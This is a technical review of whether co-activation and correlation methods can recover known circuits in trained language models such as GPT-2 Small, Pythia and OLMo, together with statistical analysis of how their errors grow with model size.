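CircuitLasso's success is good evidence that recorded activity can reveal a built-in circuit without intervention. It is weaker evidence for co-activation itself, because Yin and colleagues compared their method with EAP and EAP-IG, not with plain correlation. A linear regression would also miss the XOR connection, because A and B would both get coefficients of zero. Yin and colleagues tried a nonlinear version and found broadly the same connections, which suggests that relationships like XOR played little part in the circuits they examined.

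## Does co-activation recover known circuits in trained language models?

Nobody designed the circuits in a trained language model, so a test has to rely on circuits researchers have worked out by hand, mainly through ablation. A few of these are well enough supported to serve as references. They are still hypotheses about the model, though, so a co-activation method's results can differ from them without being wrong.

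### Circuits that people found by hand

The most studied is the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 Small, which Kevin Wang and colleagues published in 2022. Given "After Anna and Tom sat down, Tom passed the salt to", the model predicts "Anna", the name that has occurred only once. The circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 attention heads and works roughly like this:

1. Previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads detect that "Tom" has occurred before.
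2. S-inhibition heads (S for subject) bring this information to the last word and turn the attention of later heads away from "Tom".
3. Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Anna", and copy it to the output.

Two other groups of attention heads complicate any test. Backup name movers have little effect until someone ablates the name movers, and then they take over part of the ablated heads' function. Negative name movers lower the score of the correct name.

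The steps also happen at different words. Most heads in step 1 matter at the second "Tom", while the name movers matter at the last word. Correlating heads token by token would therefore miss much of this circuit. A co-activation study has to summarise each head over the whole sentence or compare activity across positions.

The greater-than task and induction are two other common references. In the greater-than task, GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. Attention heads pick up the starting year, and MLPs in the later layers raise the probability of larger numbers. Induction combines a previous-token head with induction heads in later layers.

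### Scoring a method against a human-found circuit

Suppose a method returns 20 heads for IOI, and 13 of them are among the 26 in the circuit. Its recall is 13/26, or 50 per cent, and its precision is 13/20, or 65 per cent. Twenty heads picked at random would include three or four from the circuit, for a recall of about 14 per cent.

The same calculation works for connections between components, and *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses it to test ACDC, an ablation-based search. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards. It replaces the signal on one connection with the signal from a corrupted prompt, and deletes the connection if the replacement adds less than a set threshold to the difference between the model's predictions and the original ones. On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 connections.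 All 68 were in the circuit humans had found, so precision was perfect, but these counts don't give the recall.

Running ACDC at many thresholds gave an AUC of 0.87 for IOI connections. The human-found circuit has 1,041 connections, and at that AUC about 4,000 connections from outside it would rank above a typical member. The result depended heavily on the settings. The AUC fell to 0.59 when scoring each deletion by the task's own metric instead of the whole predicted distribution, and to 0.54, barely above chance, when using zeros instead of signals from corrupted prompts.

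Conmy and colleagues warn that the human-found circuits probably include connections that don't matter and leave out some that do. A method can therefore lose recall by correctly omitting a useless connection, or lose precision by correctly finding an overlooked one. ACDC itself also tends to miss the negative name movers, which it recovered only at very low thresholds.

### Co-occurring codes in GPT-2 Small

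In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) made an early attempt to recover these circuits from activity alone. For each task they wrote 250 prompts that need the circuit and 250 close variants with no correct answer. In the IOI variants, a third person passes the salt, so nothing favours either of the first two names.

One method averages each head's output over the tokens of a prompt and trains a small SAE with 200 features on only ten prompts. The index of the most active feature then serves as a code for what the head did on that prompt. One version of the method scores each head separately, by the share of its codes that occur only on prompts that need the circuit.

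The other version uses co-activation. For every pair of heads, it counts how often codes appear together on the working prompts, excluding those that also appear together on the variants. It keeps the half of the head pairs with the highest counts and scores each head by how many of those pairs it belongs to. The whole process takes under 15 seconds on GPT-2 Small.

Both versions had a higher AUC than ACDC on IOI and greater-than, but ACDC beat the co-activation version on a third task, completing the documentation of a Python function. However, the AUC shown for ACDC is an average over two metrics, and ACDC does poorly with one of them. Based on figures from Conmy and colleagues, such an average would be about 0.73 for IOI connections, compared with 0.87 for the better metric alone. O'Neill and Bui's method is more convenient in that it doesn't require choosing a metric. They left a comparison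 with EAP-IG, the stronger gradient method, for later work.

O'Neill and Bui say that their method has higher precision and recall than its rivals, but they base the main comparison on AUC. Their IOI circuit has 40 heads, so its precision is at most 65 per cent, even if it contains all 26 heads of the human-found circuit. They chose its cutoff by maximising F1 against the human-found circuit, which is impossible when the circuit is unknown. However, nearly the same cutoff was best for the greater-than task, which counts in the method's favour.

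The 40 heads support the behaviour. O'Neill and Bui replaced the outputs of all the remaining heads with their outputs on corrupted prompts, and measured how far the correct name's logit (the model's raw score for a token) exceeded the other name's. The difference was 3.62, compared with 3.55 for the full model, 4.11 for the human-found circuit and −2.23 for 40 heads chosen at random from the rest. The method also found the negative name movers, perhaps because a code does not depend on whether a head helps or harms the answer.

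This is the best evidence that co-occurrence can recover a human-found circuit, but the result depends heavily on the contrast between the two sets of prompts. Someone has to know the behaviour in advance and write variants that switch the circuit off. Human-found circuits may also contain connections that correlate with the behaviour without causing it, as O'Neill and Bui note, and a correlational method would get credit for finding those too.

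### Modules of SAE features

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B and tested them by intervention instead of comparing them with a human-found circuit. They used prompts such as one that lists three countries with their capitals and then asks for China's. In each layer, they took the five most active features at every token, then linked features in adjacent layers if their correlation over the prompt exceeded 0.9. They dropped features that fire on more than 1 per cent of ordinary text and treated each remaining connected group as a module.

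A prompt like this has only about 30 tokens. Two features that both fire on the word "China" and nowhere else have a correlation close to 1, regardless of what each does in the model. The threshold therefore finds features that respond to the same words, and the intervention is needed to test whether they affect the output. For most prompts, two or three modules affected the output far more than the others.

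Deng and colleagues then switched off one module and amplified another. With the China module off and the Nigeria module amplified, a question about China's language produced "English". The table gives the share of attempts that produced the intended answer when the researchers changed the concept (such as the country), the relation (such as capital or language), or both.

| Task | Concept changed | Relation changed | Both changed |
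|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Changing verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The country results are strong, since an unrelated group of features would hardly ever turn a question about China into a correct answer about Nigeria. But for countries, Deng and colleagues ablated the candidate modules they had found from correlations and kept those that changed the predictions most systematically. For the other tasks, single modules didn't work, so they combined several that had large effects. The success rates are therefore for modules already selected for their causal effects. Steering a verb towards its synonym, antonym or past tense never worked.

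A module that controls an answer may also be only part of the mechanism. Amplifying the features for Nigeria could change the answer by changing which country the model represents, while the components that look up that country's language remain outside the module.

### Clusters of attention heads

Xu ran the most direct test on trained models by clustering attention heads and then ablating a cluster. Xu tested two dense models, OLMo 1B and Pythia 1B, and one mixture-of-experts model, OLMoE-1B-7B. Each dense model was run on 2,000 natural passages and 2,000 synthetic sequences that call for induction.

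The procedure has five steps:

1. At one chosen position in each text, record the largest attention weight of every head. A high value means that the head is focused on a single token.
2. Mark each head as "on" for the half of the texts where this value is above the head's own median.
3. Fit Ising couplings between the heads and cluster them by the strength of the couplings.
4. Choose one cluster and set the output of its heads to zero.
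5. Compare the damage with that from five random sets of the same number of heads.

Xu measured the loss (the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token), the accuracy, and the correct token's logit. The z-scores below give the distance from the average of the random sets, in units of their standard deviation.

| Test | Heads ablated | Change in loss | Change in loss, random sets | z, loss | Change in accuracy | Change in logit | z, logit |
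|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 | +1.8 | −0.75 points | −1.57 | −2.7 |
| Pythia, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 | +2.1 | — | −0.64 | −2.1 |
| OLMo, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | +36.4 | −17.4 points | −4.88 | −50.9 |
| Pythia, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 | +2.0 | −6.8 points | −3.00 | −52.5 |

All four clusters passed, although Xu calls the Pythia result on synthetic text a weak pass. That cluster spans seven layers and contains 10 of the 13 heads classified as previous-token heads (77 per cent recall), but those 10 heads make up only 40 per cent of its members.

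The z-scores exaggerate the differences between the tests. For loss, OLMo's cluster on natural text has a z-score of 36 and its cluster on synthetic text has 1.8, yet the second did more damage. The random sets on natural text happened to have nearly identical effects, so the standard deviation was tiny, as Xu also points out. A loss increase of 1.44 means that the probability of the correct token fell to about a quarter of what it was, on a geometric average, which is a large effect.

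For Pythia on natural text, the logit's z-score of −52.5 is even less informative. Lowering every token's logit by the same amount leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The correct token's logit fell by 3.00 but the loss rose by only 0.05, so the other logits must have fallen by nearly as much overall. Xu attributes the gap to later layers that make up for the missing heads, and recommends the logit as the main measure. Accuracy is better evidence here, and its fall from 27.9 to 21.1 per cent shows real but moderate damage.

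### How much do the four passes show?

On the synthetic text, the models could hardly do the task even before ablation. OLMo got 20 of 2,000 answers right (1 per cent), and ablation reduced this to five. Its loss rose from 9.5 to 11.3, which is worse than the 10.8 that guessing uniformly among about 50,000 tokens would give. Pythia's results are similar. Ablating these heads clearly harms the models, but a model that almost never completes the pattern provides little evidence about which circuit completes it. The two tests on natural text are therefore more persuasive.

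Five random sets are also very few. A cluster no different from a random set would still have a one in six chance of doing the most damage of the six. A standard deviation estimated from five values is typically off by about a third. The tests are more convincing together, since four clusters no different from random sets would all rank first in their tests only about once in 1,300 tries.

However, the clusters could have come first because their heads are in early layers. On natural text, OLMo's ten heads are all in the first two of its 16 layers, and Pythia's nine are all in the first four. Xu's general procedure draws the random heads from the whole model, so a random set for OLMo would typically include only about one head from the first two layers. Every later layer depends on the early ones, so removing ten early heads might be unusually harmful whether or not they are active together.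 In the synthetic tests, Xu drew the random sets from the same layers as the cluster, and the z-scores for loss were about 2. Using the same control on natural text, with a few hundred random sets, would show how much of the large effect is due to co-activation.

The choice of cluster wasn't fully unsupervised either. Xu had labels for many heads, based on where they attend, such as to the previous token or the first one. Xu used these labels to help choose both the number of clusters and the cluster to ablate, preferring clusters whose labelled heads were of one type. For example, OLMo's five heads on synthetic text are all self-attention heads in the first layer. Ablating self-attention heads from that layer without regard to co-activation might have done as much damage, and a comparison with random sets of mixed heads can't rule this out.

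Xu repeated the ablations at earlier stages of training and found that the labels are an uncertain guide to function. In an early version of Pythia 1B, the heads that would later be labeled previous-token heads already had an attention pattern more than twice as strong as the label requires, but ablating them did no damage. In an early version of OLMo 1B, the heads that would later attend to the first token showed no sign of doing so, yet ablating them reduced accuracy far more than ablating random heads did.

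Clusters also changed with the text. On the same model, clusters from synthetic and natural text had an ARI between 0.00 and 0.15, so they were almost unrelated. The Ising fit wasn't clearly worth the computation, because mutual information, a simpler pairwise measure, agreed with the labels about twice as well in the dense models. However, Xu didn't ablate the mutual information clusters.

### The cluster that failed in OLMoE

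On natural text, the clusters in OLMoE had an ARI of 0.006 with the labels, compared with 0.20 for OLMo and 0.35 for Pythia. Xu suspected that heads work together differently depending on which experts the model uses. Sorting the texts into four groups by expert use and fitting each group separately raised the ARI to 0.19 in one group of 637 texts.

To check that this wasn't luck, Xu randomly divided the texts into four groups, ten times. The best ARI in each division averaged 0.085, with a standard deviation of 0.035, and never exceeded 0.151. The ARI for the group sorted by experts was 3.05 standard deviations above that average. Xu then ablated that group's most isolated cluster, which had 22 heads.

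| Texts | Change in loss | Change in loss, random sets | z, loss | Change in accuracy | Change in logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group that produced the cluster | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 | −5.6 | −1.7 points | −1.52 |
| All other texts | −1.25 | −0.20 ± 0.07 | −12.9 | +1.2 points | +0.24 |

Removing the cluster improved the loss, more so on texts outside the group. Xu concludes that these heads mostly add noise and that the cluster isn't a circuit. On the group's own texts, though, the correct token's logit fell. Xu describes this as a change in the wrong direction, but by the paper's own criteria a falling logit is damage, and this fall is as large as the one in OLMo's synthetic test. A better reason to discount the fall is that logits can shift without changing the predictions.

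Accuracy barely changed in either group, so the cluster doesn't seem necessary for these predictions. On the texts outside the group, the loss was already 7.65 before ablation, which suggests the model made many confident mistakes. Ablation could lower the loss by making the model less sure of its wrong answers without correcting many of them, so the lower loss may not mean that the heads were harmful.

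The significant statistic, 3.05, is also only weakly linked to the failed cluster. It measures how well a clustering agrees with the labels, but only two of the 22 ablated heads have a label. The test therefore shows that a clustering can beat a random baseline even when one of its clusters doesn't matter, but it doesn't show that clusters matching the labels fail in mixture-of-experts models.

Xu concludes that co-activation can help identify candidate circuits but only ablation can confirm them, and makes no general claim about dense models, other mixture-of-experts models or SAE features. Xu used only zero ablation, which can push a model far outside its normal range, and accepts that the contrast between dense models and OLMoE might reverse under a gentler method. That is a serious possibility, given how much the choice of ablation changed the results on built-in circuits.

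### What causal methods recover

A co-activation method's recall is hard to interpret without results from other methods. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) used their CircuitKIT library to run six circuit-discovery methods on the indirect object identification (IOI) task in GPT-2 Small. They compared each method's 15 highest-ranked components with a list of 15 canonical IOI heads.

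The patching score in the table measures how much of the behaviour remains when components outside the circuit receive signals from a corrupted prompt. The ablation score measures the same thing with zeros in place of those signals. For both scores, 1 is the full model's behaviour and 0 is the level on corrupted prompts.

| Method | Canonical heads found | Recall | Patching score | Ablation score |
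|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 9 | 60% | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| EAP-IG | 9 | 60% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| EAP-GP | 10 | 67% | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| IBCircuit | 5 | 33% | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| ACDC | 2 | 13% | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| CD-T | 0 | 0% | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The three EAP methods, all based on gradients, found 60 to 67 per cent of the listed heads. This is far above chance, since fifteen components chosen at random from the model's 144 heads and 12 MLPs would include one or two of them. A co-activation method that found 60 per cent of these heads would match good causal methods, but no published study appears to have tested one on this list.

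The recall counts only the top 15 components, while the two behaviour scores use larger circuits, so these results do not show that 15 components containing nine or ten canonical heads fully reproduce the behaviour. At the same setting, the Llama circuits that Seth and colleagues tested kept 70 per cent of all components. A perfect patching score is much easier to reach with that many.

CD-T, which traces the relevant part of each activation forward through the model, recovered most of the behaviour without finding any canonical heads. Twelve of its top 15 components are MLPs, and the canonical list contains only heads, so it could have scored at most 20 per cent. ACDC found two canonical heads, about as many as chance would give, although Conmy and colleagues had reported an AUC of 0.88 for it on IOI heads. Seth and colleagues attribute its poor result to forcing a variable number of connections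 into a fixed number of components. O'Neill and Bui used a longer reference list of 26 heads, so a method could find 11 of those and still have a recall of zero on the shorter list.

### Does low recall always mean failure?

A model may have several circuits that do the same job, so a method could miss much of the reference and still find a working mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this on five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, that had to copy a word from earlier in a random sequence. They used several groups of words, including rare, common and very common ones. For each model, they ran ACDC three times per group, with fresh words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

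In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27 per cent of the connections recurred in all three runs on the same group. The average Jaccard similarity between two runs was 0.385. If the circuits are of equal size, a second run of the same algorithm on the same task would therefore recover about 56 per cent of the connections found by the first. Yet each circuit worked almost equally well on the data from the other runs, where its accuracy was 99.0 to 101.7 per cent of its accuracy on its own data.

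Some connections were more replaceable than others. Those that appeared for every group of words were much more stable between runs, but in Pythia-1.4B they gave only 14 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy. Adding the connections that appeared for at least three of the five groups closed at least 99 per cent of the gap in every model but the smallest. Connections found for only one group had zero accuracy alone, but when Bayat Makou and colleagues added them to the shared connections, they helped almost equally on all the groups. Many of them are probably alternative routes, and the model needs some of these but no particular one.

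Bayat Makou and colleagues checked that their tests could detect different mechanisms, because tests that couldn't would also make circuits look interchangeable. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In six of the models, ablations confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the tests correctly found different circuits in all six. The main result covers copying and, in a smaller experiment, subject–verb agreement. Nobody has shown that it applies to IOI, although the backup name movers make it plausible.

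Recall would be more informative if the reference circuit gave more weight to connections that recur in repeated runs, because a method that misses those has probably missed the mechanism, while one that misses the rest may have found another route. Telling these cases apart requires testing the proposed circuit by intervention, and the result depends on which connections the test keeps. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of a selected component, instead of only those ACDC had chosen, the accuracy of the shared core rose by 22 to 85 percentage points. O'Neill and Bui also kept whole heads, so connections that their method never identified may account for part of their 40-head circuit's good performance.

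## Which errors grow as a model gets larger?

Most of these tests used small models, and an error that is harmless in a small model may matter in a larger one. No published study appears to have measured how these errors change with model size, but formulas exist for most of them. The figures below are calculated from those formulas unless a study is named. The calculations assume that tokens are independent, so the sampling errors would be larger on real text.

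### More pairs, only slightly more tokens

A larger model has more pairs that can look related by chance. Cai and Jiang (2011), in *Limiting Laws of Coherence of Random Matrices*, proved that for N unrelated units and T independent tokens, the largest chance correlation approaches 2√(ln N / T). In terms of the number of pairs p, which is about N²/2, that is roughly

√(2 ln p / T).

The largest chance correlation grows very slowly with model size because it depends on the logarithm of the number of neuron pairs. Llama 3 405B has 33,000 times as many pairs as GPT-2 Small, but it needs only 1.5 times as many tokens to keep this error at the same level. For a limit of 0.05, it needs about 25,000 tokens instead of 16,000.

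The number of false pairs grows much faster if the tokens and the cutoff stay the same. On 10,000 tokens, about 390 unrelated pairs in GPT-2 Small would have a correlation above 0.05 or below -0.05, compared with 13 million in the Llama model. Copying the small model's settings would therefore produce a list full of false pairs, but again a modest increase, to 18,000 tokens, would bring the Llama figure back to about 390.

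The number of true pairs may grow more slowly than the number of false ones. Dravid and colleagues found that the number of neurons with a match in another model grows as the total number of neurons to the power of 0.5 to 0.7. Going from 40,000 neurons to 2 million would multiply the matches by 7 to 15 and the candidate pairs by 2,500. Strong pairs within a single model could scale differently, but if their number also grows slowly, the same false-positive rate would reduce precision far more in a large model.

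Cai and Jiang's theorem assumes that all units follow the same distribution, with no extreme values. This is an acceptable approximation for units that are often active, but not for a unit that fires on one token in 100,000. Such rare units become more common as SAE dictionaries get wider.

### Rare features

Researchers often use wider dictionaries for larger models, but the number of features active on each token changes much less. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom compared seven SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 49,152 features, and found that the average number of active features rose at first, then levelled off at around 30. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same targets of 80 or 160 active features for dictionaries of 16,000 and 65,000 features on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. The dictionaries in *Qwen-Scope* (2026)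 have 32,000 to 128,000 features, of which 50 or 100 are active. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes dictionaries of up to 34 million features trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with fewer than 300 features active on a token on average.

If k of N features are active on each token, the average feature fires on a share k/N of tokens. Two independent features with that firing rate will fire together about

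T × (k/N)²

times in T tokens. The table applies this to the narrowest and widest dictionaries that Clarke and colleagues used, with their sample of 2.048 million tokens and 30 active features in both cases.

| For two average, unrelated features | Width 768 | Width 49,152 |
|---|---|---|
| Firings of each feature | 80,000 | 1,250 |
| Joint firings expected by chance | 3,125 | 0.76 |
| Jaccard similarity expected by chance | 0.020 | 0.0003 |
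| Standard error of phi | 0.0007 | 0.0007 |
| Probability of no joint firings | practically zero | 47% |

The narrow dictionary actually has fewer than 30 active features, so the table overstates its joint firings. With 15 active, there would be 781 joint firings, still a thousand times as many as in the wide dictionary.

Jaccard similarity, which Clarke and colleagues used, isn't comparable between the two widths. A cutoff of 0.01 would accept practically every unrelated pair of average features in the narrow dictionary and reject practically every one in the wide dictionary. If a study found that Jaccard scores fall as dictionaries widen, part of the fall would come from arithmetic rather than from how the features relate to each other.

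Phi corrects for chance, so unrelated pairs average zero at both widths. But in the wide dictionary it can no longer detect features that fire together less often than chance. Two average features that never fire together have a phi of −0.041 at width 768, which is 58 standard errors below zero. At width 49,152 their phi is −0.0006, less than one standard error below zero, and nearly half of all unrelated pairs would have the same score. This affects features that split a concept, such as those for the days of the week.

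Strong positive pairs are much easier to find than pairs that avoid each other. If two average features in the wide dictionary share half their firings, they fire together 625 times, compared with 0.76 expected by chance. Finding such pairs only requires each feature to fire often enough, so the number of tokens has to grow in proportion to the width. In this example, a dictionary 64 times as wide needs 131 million tokens. Detecting avoidance as reliably as before requires the expected number of chance joint firings to stay the same, so the number of tokens has to grow with the square of the width, to 8.4 billion.

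In the largest Claude dictionary, two average features would need about 125 billion tokens to fire together ten times by chance. Templeton and colleagues found that about 2 per cent of features in the 1-million-feature dictionary, 35 per cent in the 4-million one and 65 per cent in the 34-million one never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. Such a sample would therefore give a defined phi for 96, 42 and 12 per cent of the pairs respectively. Templeton and colleagues expect better training to reduce the number of dead features. Some may also be rare rather than dead, since a feature that fires on average once in 10 million tokens has a 37 per cent chance of not firing in a sample of that size.

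Real firing rates are very uneven, so calculations for average features overstate how reliably most pairs can be estimated. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) counted joint firings between an MLP's input and output features over 10,000 web documents. Among pairs that fired together at least once, the median count was 3 in Pythia-70M, 2 in Pythia-160M and 6 in Pythia-410M, while the means were 179, 63 and 119. A few pairs account for most of the joint firings, and the typical pair has too few for a reliable estimate.

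The number of false strong pairs among the rarest features also increases with dictionary width. If a tenth of the features fire only ten times each in 2 million tokens, independently of one another, any two that fire together once by chance get a phi of about 0.1. The expected number of such pairs is 0.14 at width 768, about 590 at width 49,152 and about 270,000 at a width of one million. A test at width 768 would therefore probably contain no such pairs.

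Researchers who model language have long had the same difficulty with words. *Similarity-Based Models of Word Cooccurrence Probabilities* (Dagan, Lee and Pereira, 2008) cites a study that split a million-word collection into two parts, one three times the size of the other. Twelve per cent of the adjacent word pairs in the smaller part never occurred in the larger part. Another study estimated that 14.7 per cent of the word triples in any new text would be missing from a collection of 366 million words. A count of zero is therefore weak evidence that a combination doesn't occur.

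Ignoring pairs with low counts removes many chance coincidences, but it also discards information. Dagan and colleagues estimated the probability of unseen word pairs from the behaviour of similar words, and their estimates got noticeably worse when they left out pairs that occurred exactly once. A method like this might fill gaps in a table of SAE features, but it would assume that similar features have similar partners, which is often what a co-activation study is meant to test.

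### How crowded is the sketch?

The noise factor of a count sketch is roughly the square root of the number of pairs per bucket. The table shows the results of Dai and colleagues' formula for two of the settings they used.

| | Tests against an exact matrix | DNA run with 2 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 499,500 | 144 trillion |
| Buckets per table | 20,000 | 100 million |
| Pairs per bucket | 25 | 1.44 million |
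| Noise factor, one table | 5 | 1,200 |
| Noise factor, five tables | 3 | 670 |
| Samples | 6,000 to 400,000 | 13 million |
| Standard error of a correlation, five tables | 0.04 to 0.005 | 0.19 |

Each bucket in the DNA run held almost three times as many pairs as an entire exact test. The DNA run used more samples, which made up for part of the difference, but its standard error was still 5 to 40 times as large. Good scores in the exact tests were therefore no reason to expect the DNA run to work.

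Keeping the number of pairs per bucket constant keeps the noise factor constant, but the sketch then grows with the square of the number of neurons. For GPT-2 Small, five tables of ten million buckets take 200 megabytes. With the same number of pairs per bucket, the sketch for the Llama model would take 6.6 terabytes, compared with 90 terabytes for the exact table. If memory grew only in proportion to the number of neurons, each bucket would hold 182 times as many pairs, and reducing the random noise to its original level would take 182 times as many tokens.

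Collisions between two strong pairs may become rarer in a larger model. If every neuron had ten strong partners, the number of strong pairs would grow in proportion to the number of neurons, while the number of buckets would grow with the square of the number of neurons. In any one table, the chance that a strong pair shares its bucket with another strong pair would then fall from about 1.8 per cent for GPT-2 Small to 0.01 per cent for the Llama model. If strong pairs were instead a fixed share of all pairs, the chance would stay the same.

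### Why did the DNA run work?

ASCS succeeded with 2 gigabytes partly because almost perfectly correlated pairs are the easiest to find. A correlation of 1 is more than five standard errors from zero even at this level of noise, so ASCS can separate the strong pairs from most of the weak ones during the run.

The data were also sparse. The 13 million samples, with about 71,000 pairs each, made at most 930 billion additions, so at least 99.4 per cent of the 144 trillion pairs never added anything to any bucket. Sparsity alone doesn't reduce the random noise, because rare features produce fewer but larger products after scaling to equal variance. But pairs that never occur together can't build up the kind of weak background correlations that more data would not average out. Sparsity wasn't sufficient either, since the plain sketch did poorly on the same data with the same memory.

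Dense neurons have a background of small correlations. Each MLP layer of GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons that all take their input from a residual stream of 768 numbers, so their weighted sums can't all be uncorrelated. The root-mean-square correlation across pairs must be at least about 0.03. The nonlinear function that follows will change this figure but probably won't remove the correlations. With 1.44 million pairs per bucket, correlations of 0.03 with random signs would add an error of about 37 to a bucket, while a true correlation can't exceed 1.

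The minimum background correlation is lower in larger models because their residual streams are wider. For a layer of the Llama model, with 53,248 neurons and a stream of 16,384 numbers, it is about 0.0065. Actual correlations may not fall that far. Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) found in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* that the activations of larger models vary in fewer effective dimensions relative to their size. The background therefore has to be measured in the large model, for example from the exact correlations of a few thousand randomly chosen neurons.

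Another option is to make the neurons sparse by setting small activations to zero. Szatkowski and colleagues kept only the largest activations in each layer and measured how many they could remove before a model lost more than 1 per cent of its performance. They could generally remove more from larger models. This is encouraging for sketching, but the correlations between a model's neurons can change even if its performance doesn't, so the new matrix would still need to be compared with the original.

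The type of neuron also matters. *Sparsing Law* (2024) compared models that use ReLU, which outputs exact zeros, with models that use SiLU, a smoother function common in recent language models. The ReLU models were much sparser. Training on more data made them sparser still but made the SiLU models denser. A sketch that worked on a small ReLU model could therefore fail on a large SiLU model for reasons unrelated to the number of neurons.

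Sketching each unit's activations instead of the pairs avoids most of this growth. In the search by Peng and colleagues, which used 512 numbers per unit, one of 131,072 unrelated features could reach the top 32 by chance with an estimated correlation of about 0.15. Among the Llama model's 6.7 million neurons, this threshold would rise to 0.20 with the same 512 numbers, and using 1.6 times as many would bring it back to 0.15. Real background correlations would add more competitors, so the candidate list might also have to be longer.

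### Clustering has no such formula

Grouping units before comparing them misses every strong pair whose units are in different groups. If the groups are random, recall is about one divided by the number of groups for any model. For any useful grouping, recall depends on where the model's strong pairs are.

Grouping neurons by layer shows why. The table gives recall for GPT-2 Small (12 layers) and the Llama model (126 layers) under four assumptions about the strong pairs.

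| Where the strong pairs are | Recall, GPT-2 Small | Recall, Llama 3 405B |
|---|---|---|
| All within layers | 100% | 100% |
| Half within layers, half between adjacent layers | 50% | 50% |
| Spread evenly over all pairs of neurons | 8.3% | 0.8% |
| All between different layers | 0% | 0% |

The number of neurons, layers and strong pairs can be the same in all four cases, so no formula based on those numbers can predict the recall. An exact matrix for GPT-2 Small would show which case applies to that model, but not whether the Llama model is arranged the same way.

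Grouping neurons by the type of document that activates them could miss fewer strong pairs in a larger model. Dravid and colleagues found that the neurons shared between models specialise more in domains such as code and mathematics as the models grow. If their strong partners specialise in the same domains, more of the strong pairs would fall within the same group.

False links are more predictable. Some methods link every pair above a cutoff and treat each connected set of units as a cluster. If false links fall at random, one giant cluster forms once the average unit has more than one false link. In the earlier example with 10,000 tokens and a cutoff of 0.05, the average neuron has 0.02 false links in GPT-2 Small and 3.8 in the Llama model. About 98 per cent of the Llama model's neurons would therefore end up in a single cluster. Using 18,000 tokens, which reduces false pairs, would also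 prevent this.

Clarke and colleagues avoided giant clusters by raising the cutoff until the largest cluster had at most 200 features. That limit is 26 per cent of their narrowest dictionary and 0.4 per cent of their widest. It isn't obvious whether a fair comparison should hold constant the maximum number of features in a cluster, the maximum share of the dictionary or the cutoff, and each choice could lead to a different conclusion about how clusters change with size.

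A small test is most useful if it reproduces the conditions that cause the error in the large model. For rare features, the test could use the full sample and the small dictionary's rarest features, those that fire at the same rates as features in the large dictionary. Shortening the sample instead would match only the number of joint firings expected by chance. At width 768, a 500-token sample would give 0.76 per pair, the same as the full sample at width 49,152, but each feature would fire only 20 times instead of 1,250.

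| Method and error | What to hold fixed when scaling | Can a small test reveal the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling: false pairs among frequently active units | ln(pairs) / tokens | Yes, and the formula predicts the growth |
| Token sampling: missed strong pairs among rare features | Firings per feature | Yes, if it includes equally rare features |
| Token sampling: features that avoid each other | Chance joint firings per pair | Yes, if it includes equally rare features |
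| Count sketch: random noise | Pairs per bucket / tokens | Yes, with a sketch small enough to be equally crowded |
| Count sketch: background correlations | Typical background correlation × √(pairs per bucket) | Only if the large model has a similar background |
| Sketches of single units: false candidates | ln(units) / numbers per sketch | Yes, if background correlations are similar |
| Grouping before comparing: missed pairs | Share of strong pairs that cross groups | No, this has to be measured in the large model |
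| Clustering by links: false mergers | False links per unit | Yes, if it counts false links as well as inspecting the clusters |

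## Have results from small models held in larger ones?

Formulas can predict how sampling errors and collisions grow with model size, but only measurements at several sizes can show whether findings from small models hold in larger ones. Researchers have measured this mostly for circuits and causal effects, and less often for co-activation. The same algorithms appear in models of very different sizes, but rankings of methods have changed between small-scale and large-scale tests more than once.

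### The same algorithm in different heads

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained these models on the same text, so differences between them come mainly from their size. The tasks were indirect object identification (IOI), greater-than, subject–verb agreement and choosing a pronoun of the right gender. For each task, the team scored every connection with the gradient method EAP-IG, then searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80 per cent of the model's performance.

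For indirect object identification (IOI), researchers worked out the algorithm by hand in the 160-million-parameter model, then checked whether larger models also use it. They ablated the heads responsible for each step and divided the effect by the effect of ablating everything that could have fed into that step. This ratio was generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the heads that produce the answer.

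The heads were less stable than the algorithm. Larger models used more components, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 between model size and circuit size. The circuit in the 160-million-parameter model has no duplicate-token heads, though circuits in other Pythia models do. One of its heads started moving names after 4 billion tokens of training and stopped at 30 billion, while the model's performance on the task held steady. The heads also differed between model families. Pythia's counterparts of the negative name movers in GPT-2 Small help with the task because they lower the score of the wrong name.

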